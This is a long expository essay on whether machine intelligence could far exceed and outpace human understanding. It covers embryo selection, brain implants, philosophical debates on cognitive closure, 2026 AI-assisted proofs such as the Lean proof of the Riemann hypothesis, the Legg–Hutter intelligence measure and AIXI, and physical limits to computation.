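Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could in principle raise their child's expected intelligence by choosing among embryos on the basis of their genes. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the gain in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), assuming that the genetic differences a test could detect between embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average, so the expected gain from choosing it is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Choosing the best of a hundred would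 add only about 7 more.

Genetic prediction turned out to be much weaker than this. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that the technology of the time would produce an average gain of about 2.5 points, though the outcome for any one child could vary widely. Better predictors would raise that figure, but a child selected today would still take more than twenty years to become a researcher.

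Shulman and Bostrom also considered a more radical method. Laboratories would turn embryo cells into eggs and sperm and select again, going through several generations without any children being born. They thought five rounds might add up to 65 points. This would raise the limit a lot if it worked, but it relies on genetic effects continuing to add together far outside the range anyone has observed.

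Brain–computer interfaces, which record or stimulate brain activity, are already helping people with paralysis. Zheng and Meister describe an implant that decodes intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, about 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of their expert typist. Cheaper devices can be much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports a 2026 test in which one such interface reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with about 5 to 6 for an ordinary mouse.

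Elon Musk has said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aims to give people a connection fast enough to merge with AI, because typing is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) is more cautious, because all existing measurements come from people using their bodies, and thought inside the brain might be faster. But Jiang doubts that adding electrodes would speed up communication in proportion. An implant may pick up a word that the user considered and rejected, so the user still has to choose and confirm what to say. Uploading physical skills looks harder still. A pianist's brain activity is suited to that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, and would not work if copied into somebody else's brain.

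An implant that did some of the reasoning itself would avoid these problems, but the extra ability would then come from the machine. As with the chess centaurs, the question would be how much the person still adds.

### What groups can do

People have extended their abilities far more by working together than by changing their brains. Scientific American compares this to a honeybee colony, which is smarter than any of its bees. Writing lets people use what others worked out centuries ago, and instruments let them detect things that no one can see or hear. Division of labour lets a group know more than one person could learn, because thousands of people can each learn something different. A 2015 paper estimating the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have built the accelerator, run the detectors and analysed the data alone.

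The premise that the brain limits intelligence is much weaker for humanity as a whole than for individuals. Someone born 50,000 years ago probably had much the same brain as a modern engineer but had no chance of building a satellite.

Groups also have limits, however. Hofman's formula for connections applies to people as well as neurons. A team of 50 in which everyone keeps everyone else informed has 2,450 one-way lines of communication. Organisations deal with this much as brains do, by dividing into specialised departments with fewer links between them, but then people in one department may not know what another has discovered. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Frederick Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. Communication is also slow. Surgeons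 cannot copy their skills into trainees' brains, so they have to spend years teaching them.

Adding researchers brings diminishing returns too. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This may be partly because the remaining problems are harder, which would also slow any other kind of mind. But humanity cannot keep multiplying its researchers eighteenfold. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, so most further growth in the number of researchers would have to come from giving more people the education and time to do research.

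## Are there things people could never understand?

Limits on working memory and thinking speed restrict how much a person can think about at once and how quickly. A limit on what people can think about at all would matter more, because people could not overcome it with more time, better notes or more colleagues. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether people have such a limit. The famous mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 offer an imperfect test.

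### The case that people can understand anything

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Alan Turing considered what a person could calculate with paper, a pencil and a fixed list of rules, and described a simple machine that could do the same. He then showed that one such machine could imitate any other, given a description of it. Apart from their limited memory, modern computers can do this too, and so can a patient person with enough paper. That person could therefore eventually do by hand any calculation done by an AI that runs on ordinary computers. Some problems are beyond every program, including any such AI. For example, no program can work out in all cases whether another program will ever stop.

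The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that any being can understand. He compares this to the development of number systems. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, but once people had the digits 0 to 9 and a rule about their positions, they could write any whole number. A later system might be quicker to use, but it could not express any additional whole numbers. Deutsch thinks minds crossed a similar threshold when they became able to guess how something works, criticise the guess and replace it with a better one, because that process is not limited to particular subjects. Minds past this threshold would differ only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology. On this view, an AI might think a million times faster than we do, but we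 could still come to understand anything it understood.

Deutsch also compares belief in things beyond human explanation to belief in the supernatural. This part of the case is weaker, because someone can think consciousness obeys the laws of nature but doubt that human minds will ever be able to explain it.

### The case that some ideas are out of reach

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that there are things people could never understand. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that theory. Monkeys cannot grasp the theory of electrons, for example, and McGinn sees no reason why human minds should be the first without such gaps.

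McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know their own experiences by introspection, but they cannot learn about neurons that way. They learn about the brain by observing it, but they cannot observe what its owner is feeling. Scientists can infer things they have not observed, but McGinn thinks that inference from observations of the brain will only ever lead to more physical properties. We would then never discover what links the brain to consciousness, although a differently built mind might find it obvious. His claim about inference is the easiest to doubt. Physicists have arrived at curved space and quantum fields, which resemble nothing anyone has seen, and McGinn needs to explain why scientists could not make a similar leap about consciousness.

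Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky reached similar conclusions from the way minds develop. Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that a mind with any inborn structure can consider only some hypotheses, and the true one may not be among them. Chomsky, in *Reflections on Language* (1975), separates problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. In his view, abilities and limits have the same source. The inborn structure that lets a child pick up a language from a few years of overheard speech also stops the child from picking up languages of a very different design. Chomsky has also used the example of a rat, which can learn many routes through a maze but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. More time in the maze does not help, because the rat has no concept of a prime number.

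Daniel Dennett objected in a 1991 review of McGinn that animals make a poor comparison. A monkey that can't understand the answer to a question about electrons can't understand the question either, and isn't puzzled by it. People can say what they don't understand about consciousness. This is a good reply for mysteries that people can name, but it can't rule out others that nobody has been able to put into words.

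Bostrom's 2014 book applies the comparison with animals to AI and describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, in the way that humans are cleverer than other apes. Neither running a chimpanzee's brain a thousand times faster nor assembling a million chimpanzees would produce a physicist. Bostrom adds that some people of normal intelligence lack a particular mental skill, such as recognising a tune. There could equally be skills that every human lacks without anyone noticing.

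The example of the tune supports Deutsch as much as Bostrom. Somebody who cannot recognise a melody can still study acoustics, read a score and explain why one chord follows another. They can understand music, but more slowly and with more effort than someone who recognises melodies easily.

Deutsch and Bostrom agree that something important separates people from chimpanzees, but they disagree about whether another leap of that kind is possible. If the ability to explain things is like a number system, which is complete once it can represent every number, then our ancestors already took the only step there was. If it is more like eyesight, with each improvement revealing finer detail, there could be many more steps. The difference between apes and humans is a single example, and it fits both views.

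### Following a program without understanding it

Turing's result does not prove Deutsch right, because carrying out a program is different from understanding what it does. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle illustrated the difference by imagining someone who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook and boxes of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules the person passes out replies as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many critics answer that the whole system of person, rules and characters understands Chinese, but even if they are right, the person in the room still doesn't understand it.

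Someone who worked through an AI's calculations by hand would be in the same position: they could produce the AI's solution to a problem and have no idea why it was right. To understand it, they would need the relevant ideas in their own head, and Turing's result doesn't guarantee that they could acquire them. A desktop computer from 1995 could run any modern program if somebody added enough storage and loaded it, but its own software would never have written one. Deutsch's claim that people can create any explanation is therefore a separate conjecture from the theorem about computers. The main evidence for it is that people have come to understand many things their ancestors had no use for. That record is impressive but one-sided, because it cannot include ideas that people were unable to form.

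Hand calculation is also extremely slow. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* puts the slowdown at about a quadrillion to one, in which case one second of the AI's thinking would take about 32 million years. A rough calculation for a large language model gives a similar answer. Suppose that the model does 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word fragment it writes, that it writes 50 fragments a second, and that a person needs ten seconds for each sum:

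2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ sums for one second of the model's work

10¹³ × 10 seconds = 10¹⁴ seconds ≈ 3.2 million years

That is 40,000 lifetimes of 80 years each, spent calculating without sleep. If all eight billion people on Earth split the calculations and could share their results instantly, they would need about three and a half hours.

A more efficient program would need fewer operations, but there must be a maximum amount of intelligence per operation. The Foresight Institute points out that without a maximum, one person shuffling cards could eventually simulate a superintelligence in real time, which is clearly impossible. This argument doesn't establish what the maximum is, but it means that a person working with a pencil can't make up for an unlimited difference in speed by using a more efficient method.

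These figures are for copying the machine's work, and understanding it can be far quicker. Adding up every whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 by hand, at ten seconds a step, would take about 116 days. Someone who notices that the numbers form 500,000 pairs, each adding to 1,000,001, gets the answer in a minute. Teenagers can also learn ideas that took a genius to discover, such as calculus. But some results have no such shortcut. Logicians have proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic has short theorems whose shortest proofs are astronomically long. A faster machine would get through more of these proofs than a person could, even if no step was hard to grasp.

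### Would a limit of time and memory be enough?

The limit premise in the obsolescence argument requires a limit on human understanding that schooling, tools and teamwork do not remove. If Deutsch is right, a big enough computer would remove the limit, so the premise, read strictly, would be false.

Even if people could understand anything given enough time and the right tools, they could still become obsolete. The tool they would need is the AI itself, and a person who can answer a question only by asking the AI adds nothing to the answer. Work also has deadlines, and a hospital that needs a diagnosis this afternoon can't wait for a doctor who would take far longer to reach one. The argument for obsolescence therefore requires only that AI's advantage in speed and memory be too large for people to overcome in any time that matters.

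The dispute over hard limits matters more for whether people could supervise machines. If people can understand anything, then engineers given time and an honest explanation could follow a machine's plan for a new power grid and decide whether to reject it. If McGinn's kind of closure applies to the plan, no explanation would be enough, and they would have to judge the machine by its results. Teamwork would not help, because people can divide up a long document, but pooling their notes would not give them a concept that none of them can form.

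### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for ideas that machines can use and people can't, because a computer can verify a proof even if nobody understands it.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that on 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents working under their direction had found a flow that blows up when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

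At about the same time, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to prove similar results for related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained that they had extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which adds small, tight ripples to an existing flow. The broader flow amplifies the ripples until they take over, and then a still finer set begins to grow. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone, so one expert could explain at least this part of the work to another in conversation.

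On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force and, with Matei Coiculescu, a proof of the same result for Euler flows. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how the prime numbers are spread out. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this count by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine the error. He conjectured that all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from a set that mathematicians already understood.

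Alpöge began with a simpler problem in which two ideas worked together, and Claude did much of the work of applying them to the real one. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that it was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

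1. The hypothesis is stated correctly. The statement comes from Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The reasoning is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

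Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude had not added an unproved assumption. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years.

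Like the person in Searle's room, the checkers apply simple rules to symbols without understanding why the hypothesis is true, and the people who ran them didn't learn why either. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### How much people have been able to follow

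Mathematicians have had more success understanding other AI proofs. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from the previous bound of at least 41.6%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the paper and rewrote the proof concisely for experts. In October, experts also worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the zeros stay away from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts this with other recent AI proofs, which nobody had worked through.

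The three results of 20 November range from readable to almost opaque. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks them by how "digested" they are. The Euler proof comes first because its authors wrote a version for human readers. The Navier–Stokes paper comes second. It is readable in a technical sense, though Tao says it still needs a proper write-up, and its strategy is clear. A computer finds an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Experts had thought this route might work. The Riemann proof comes last because it existed only in Lean.

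The proof didn't have to be so long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000. Alpöge also guessed that most of it was unnecessary, and that seems right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines, which the same reader, at ten seconds a line, could finish in about 104 days.

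Reading every line of the proof would still not be the same as understanding it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it was 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates, but the inequality depends on thirteen statements that the guide does not yet prove. Landymore also mentions a mathematician who had worked on the problem for more than a decade and released a rival proof of under 1,000 pages. If that proof is correct, the theorem has a proof that a person can read from start to finish.

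Proofs too long for one person to understand are also not new, and they don't come only from machines. Around a hundred mathematicians spent several decades writing the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. It runs to more than 10,000 pages, and few people, if any, have ever understood all of it in detail.

So far, the obstacles seem to be length and unfamiliarity, which are soft limits. Two weeks is too short to rule out a hard limit, since at first it would look the same as slow progress. Evidence for a hard limit would be a proof that people couldn't understand for decades, even after machines had shortened it as far as they could and explained every part. People also posed all of these problems, and a search limited to questions people thought of asking would probably miss ideas beyond human reach.

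### Did the proofs need new concepts?

In March 2026 Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October he said that AI still couldn't make headway on it. The neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls both remarks in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and adds that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. The proof seems to have needed a great deal of existing mathematics at once. On a very early reading, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems that links number theory to other fields.

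To try to measure this breadth, Zador used Claude to help sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics, then counted how often a step in one field relied on a step in another. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. The three proofs that humans had found, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, scored lower. The sample is small, the sorting relied partly on file names, and Zador says he is not a mathematician.

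He compares the method to Deep Blue's, which beat Kasparov by searching further ahead than a person could. The comparison is loose, because a chess position offers a few dozen legal moves while an argument can continue in endlessly many ways, so a system that searches for proofs needs a good way to pick out the promising ones. But if the search succeeded because of its breadth, the proof is closer to an example of what Bostrom calls speed or collective superintelligence than of quality superintelligence. Each of those fields has people who understand it, although no one mathematician has mastered them all.

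It is too early to be sure. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "new ideas" in the proof that mathematicians have yet to explain. A new concept could be hard to spot, because every definition in Lean reduces to older ones. Nineteenth-century mathematicians could have written out each theorem about groups without using the word "group", and readers would have seen only long, repetitive statements about numbers and permutations. The 17 million lines may contain a similar idea that nobody has named.

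### Falling behind without a hard limit

Zador suggests that people feel they understand something when they have a theory small enough to run in their heads. A proof too big for that would be correct but not illuminating. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and deny that it is a proof. They define a proof as something that people can share and follow and that gives them insight. Their definition doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis any less certain, but it does separate knowing that a theorem is true from understanding why, which mathematicians used to get at the same time.

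The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) makes the same distinction. On 4 December the institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, called the announcement historic but said that "rigorous human understanding" was still to come. Tao had asked his colleagues that summer to give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls digestion. According to McBurnett, this includes finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof".

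People may not get round to understanding something, even if nothing in their brains prevents them. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Weather forecasting did not depend on the answer. The problem was valuable mainly for the ideas that people would develop while trying to solve it, and they have much less reason to look for those ideas if they already have the answer.

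The number of answers is growing too, and will keep growing. De Toffoli and Duede write that OpenAI released hundreds more solutions to open questions in October. If a specialist needs three months to understand one of them, 300 would take 75 years of specialists' time.

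## How far above the human level could machines go?

Machines can far surpass people only if intelligence can go far beyond the human level. IQ tests can't measure how much higher it could go, because they rank people against one another. A scale for all kinds of minds needs a definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to people.

The best-known one comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, and it includes a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. The formula for an agent's intelligence is:

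Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

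Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose there were only two environments, both adapted from games in the paper. In the first, the agent presses one of two buttons each round, and in round k it earns 1/2^k if it presses a different button from last time. An agent that always alternates earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The second is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round k earns 1/2^(k+4), so an agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in round k earns 1/2^k, so an agent that keeps climbing and sliding earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

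If the shortest programs for the two games were 3 and 5 bits long, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. Three agents that already knew the rules would score as follows:

| Agent | Buttons | Slide | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates and climbs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.073 |
| Alternates but never climbs | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.064 |
| Never alternates but climbs | 0 | 1/3 | 0.010 |

The last agent plays the more complex game perfectly but ranks a distant third because it fails at the simpler one. For the same reason, Deep Blue, which could only play chess, would score close to zero on the full measure. The maximum score here is 0.073, since no agent could do better at either game.

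### AIXI, the theoretical maximum

Hutter's AIXI is a hypothetical agent that gets the highest possible score on the full measure. It begins by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more likely, and updates those probabilities after each observation. It then considers every way the future could go and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee success every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said no and survived.

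No computer can run AIXI. To calculate K, it would have to find the shortest program that gives a certain result, but some of the shorter candidates may run for ever, and there is no general way to tell which. Even if someone supplied every value of K, considering every possible future would take impossibly long. Programmers can write approximations to AIXI that are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. But Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to make steady gains. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern engine.

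On this definition, intelligence has a maximum, which AIXI reaches. Nothing in the mathematics puts that maximum near the human level or establishes where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

The scale also depends on the choice of "reference machine", roughly the language in which a program is written, because this affects the program's length. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI has the maximum score if it and the measure use the same reference machine. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the wrong choice can make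 AIXI perform very badly. They constructed a reference machine that makes AIXI almost certain that it will go to "hell", meaning zero reward for ever, if it departs from some arbitrary routine. Unless the routine offers very poor prospects, AIXI follows it and never discovers that hell doesn't exist.

With a suitable reference machine, almost any program can score close to the maximum while the original AIXI scores close to the minimum. These machines are contrived, but nobody has found an agreed way to rule them out. So the measure gives no fixed meaning to a claim like El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's that an AI could have a million times the human capacity for solving problems.

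Researchers can only approximate universal intelligence when they test real systems, as in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *SuperARC* (2026), a newer test based on related theory, found that leading language models were far from the theoretical maximum and that newer versions often did worse than older ones. These results suggest that systems more capable than those models are possible, but a system can be far below a perfect agent and still be above people.

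### What physics allows

Physics sets limits that apply to any computer, whatever its design:

- **Landauer's principle.** Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
- **Bremermann's limit.** A computer can process at most about 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass.
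- **The Bekenstein bound.** A region of a given size and energy can hold only so much information. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the maximum is about 10⁴² bits.
- **The speed of light.** No signal can travel faster than about 300,000 kilometres per second.

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, reports criticisms of Bremermann's derivation but reaches a similar figure by a different argument. The minimum time a physical system needs to change from one distinguishable state to another gets shorter as its energy increases. A one-kilogram computer that used all its mass as energy could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. For comparison, Joseph Carlsmith, who investigated the brain's computing power for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought 10¹⁵ calculations per second were more likely than not enough to match it.

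Lloyd's figure is more than 10³⁵ times higher, but it is a poor guide to what anyone could build, because the computer would have to control as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb releases. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) argues that gravity lowers the limit to about 10⁴³ bits per second for a machine of any mass, which would still leave an enormous gap.

A more practical estimate comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the technology in nearly all present chips. They started from Landauer's minimum and raised it ten- to a hundredfold so that the chip would store bits reliably. They then multiplied by the number of transistors that switch in each calculation, and allowed for the energy lost in the wires and through leaking current. Their best estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations per joule,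 about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. The brain uses about 20 joules per second, and on the same power a chip at that limit could perform:

4.7 × 10¹⁵ calculations/J × 20 J/s ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁶ calculations/s

That is about 94 times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Chips from 2023 would provide about half the computing power of one brain. Both inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a machine with enough computing power still needs the right program. But a machine can use more than the brain's 20 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

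Estimates of how close the brain is to Landauer's limit vary widely. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain's power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, only 1.26 times the limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a study of blowflies in which each bit of visual information took about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about 17 million times the limit. The two calculations count information differently. The first uses a model in which each new pattern of electrical activity erases the last one, and it treats all of that activity as information. The second includes only information about what the fly saw. Even if the brain could hardly use less energy to handle its signals, a machine might reach the same answer with far fewer signals.

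The speed of light limits how large a fast computer can be. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of the H100, a common AI chip. But signals in the brain are far slower, travelling at roughly 13 metres per second according to surgeons' measurements. At that speed, a signal takes about 12 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 2,300 kilometres in that time, so a machine stretching from London almost to Athens could send signals end to end as quickly as a brain does.

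### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve:

| | People | Digital systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Input and output** | About 10 bits per second in deliberate tasks | Can read several books in seconds |
| **Processing speed** | Depends on neurons | Rises with faster chips, or more of them |
| **Memory** | About four items in mind at once | Much larger working memory, and can memorise large parts of the internet |
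| **Moving between machines** | Impossible | Can move to a better computer, perhaps while running |
| **Copying** | Every child has to learn from the beginning | Exact copies, including everything learned |
| **Shared learning** | Slow teaching through speech and writing | Direct exchange of experience between copies |

The ability to copy a trained AI may matter most. Each human surgeon takes years to train, but a company that had trained one AI surgeon could run a thousand copies the same day if it had enough computers and robots. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about research. Chip-makers took decades to increase their research effort eighteenfold, but a company with AI researchers could run about twenty times as many within hours by taking computers off other work.

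Copies can also learn from one another without talking. If many copies of a neural network have different experiences, engineers can average the resulting adjustments and apply them to every copy. But a recording of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn from, for example because it leaves out what that person knew.

Identical copies also make identical mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of a program with the same 60% chance all give the same answer, their vote will be right only 60% of the time. Engineers can give the copies different information or training, but Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of similar models can gain from working together.

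The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication has helped people by forcing us to form compact ideas about the world. A machine without this limit may never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to give machines many of our ideas anyway, although it may not teach them to form their own.

Genewein and colleagues think that millions of AIs working together might outperform any human organisation, even if no single AI ever became much cleverer than a person.

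### Is intelligence a single scale?

Kevin Kelly, who helped found the magazine Wired, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where thousands of acorns are for years, which no person could do. Kelly also expects every mind to involve trade-offs, so that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

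The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Kelly and to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. It accepts that nothing can be best at everything but attributes many of the brain's trade-offs to evolution. A brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on the energy that a body can spare and cope with life in a group, where being likeable can help more than being right. Engineers can ignore these constraints. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on the rest, whereas they would tend to do worse on the others if mental skills traded off against one another.

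Obsolescence doesn't require a clear ranking of minds, although Kelly is right that two minds with different strengths may not have one. If machines were better than people at every useful task, they would rank higher however anyone weighted the tasks. A single machine wouldn't have to do them all. Tractors, lorries and trains together replaced the working horse, although none of them could do everything a horse did.

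Kelly also argues that intelligence must be finite because every physical quantity is, and asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" For speed, memory and communication, the physical limits are good evidence that we are not the limit. A finite limit can also be very far away. Temperature, one of Kelly's examples, has a clear meaning in present physics up to about 10³² kelvins, and the human body is at about 310 kelvins.

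### Does the environment hold intelligence back?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a person's intelligence depends not only on a brain but also on a body, an upbringing and a civilisation full of books and tools. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, and children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak. Most people with exceptionally high IQs never solve an exceptional problem. Chollet concluded that a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them.

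Intelligence depends on brains as well as surroundings. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and for nine months raised her alongside their baby son. Gua was ahead of him at several tasks but never learned to talk. Human brains differ much less from one another than from a chimpanzee's, so we can infer little from the ordinary careers of people with high IQs about a mind that differed from ours as much as ours does from Gua's.

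An AI can learn from most of what people have written and use their software and laboratory equipment, so it doesn't start out like a child alone in a forest. Chollet's objection works better against a single machine that improves itself in isolation than against millions of machines with access to these resources.

The neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle argued in 2025 that intelligence levels off rather than rising without end. The Legg–Hutter measure also has an upper limit, since no agent can score higher than AIXI. But the existence of a limit doesn't show whether it is near the human level or far above it, which is what matters for obsolescence.

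A small gain near the top of a curve can also make a large difference in practice. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 37% of such projects, while one who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete about 90%.

### Could AI run out of concepts?

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed an "abstraction barrier" that might stop AI near the human level. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, which already divides the world into human concepts such as force and cause. They may become very good at combining those concepts without ever being able to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as a current one, but text containing only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model would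 develop general relativity.

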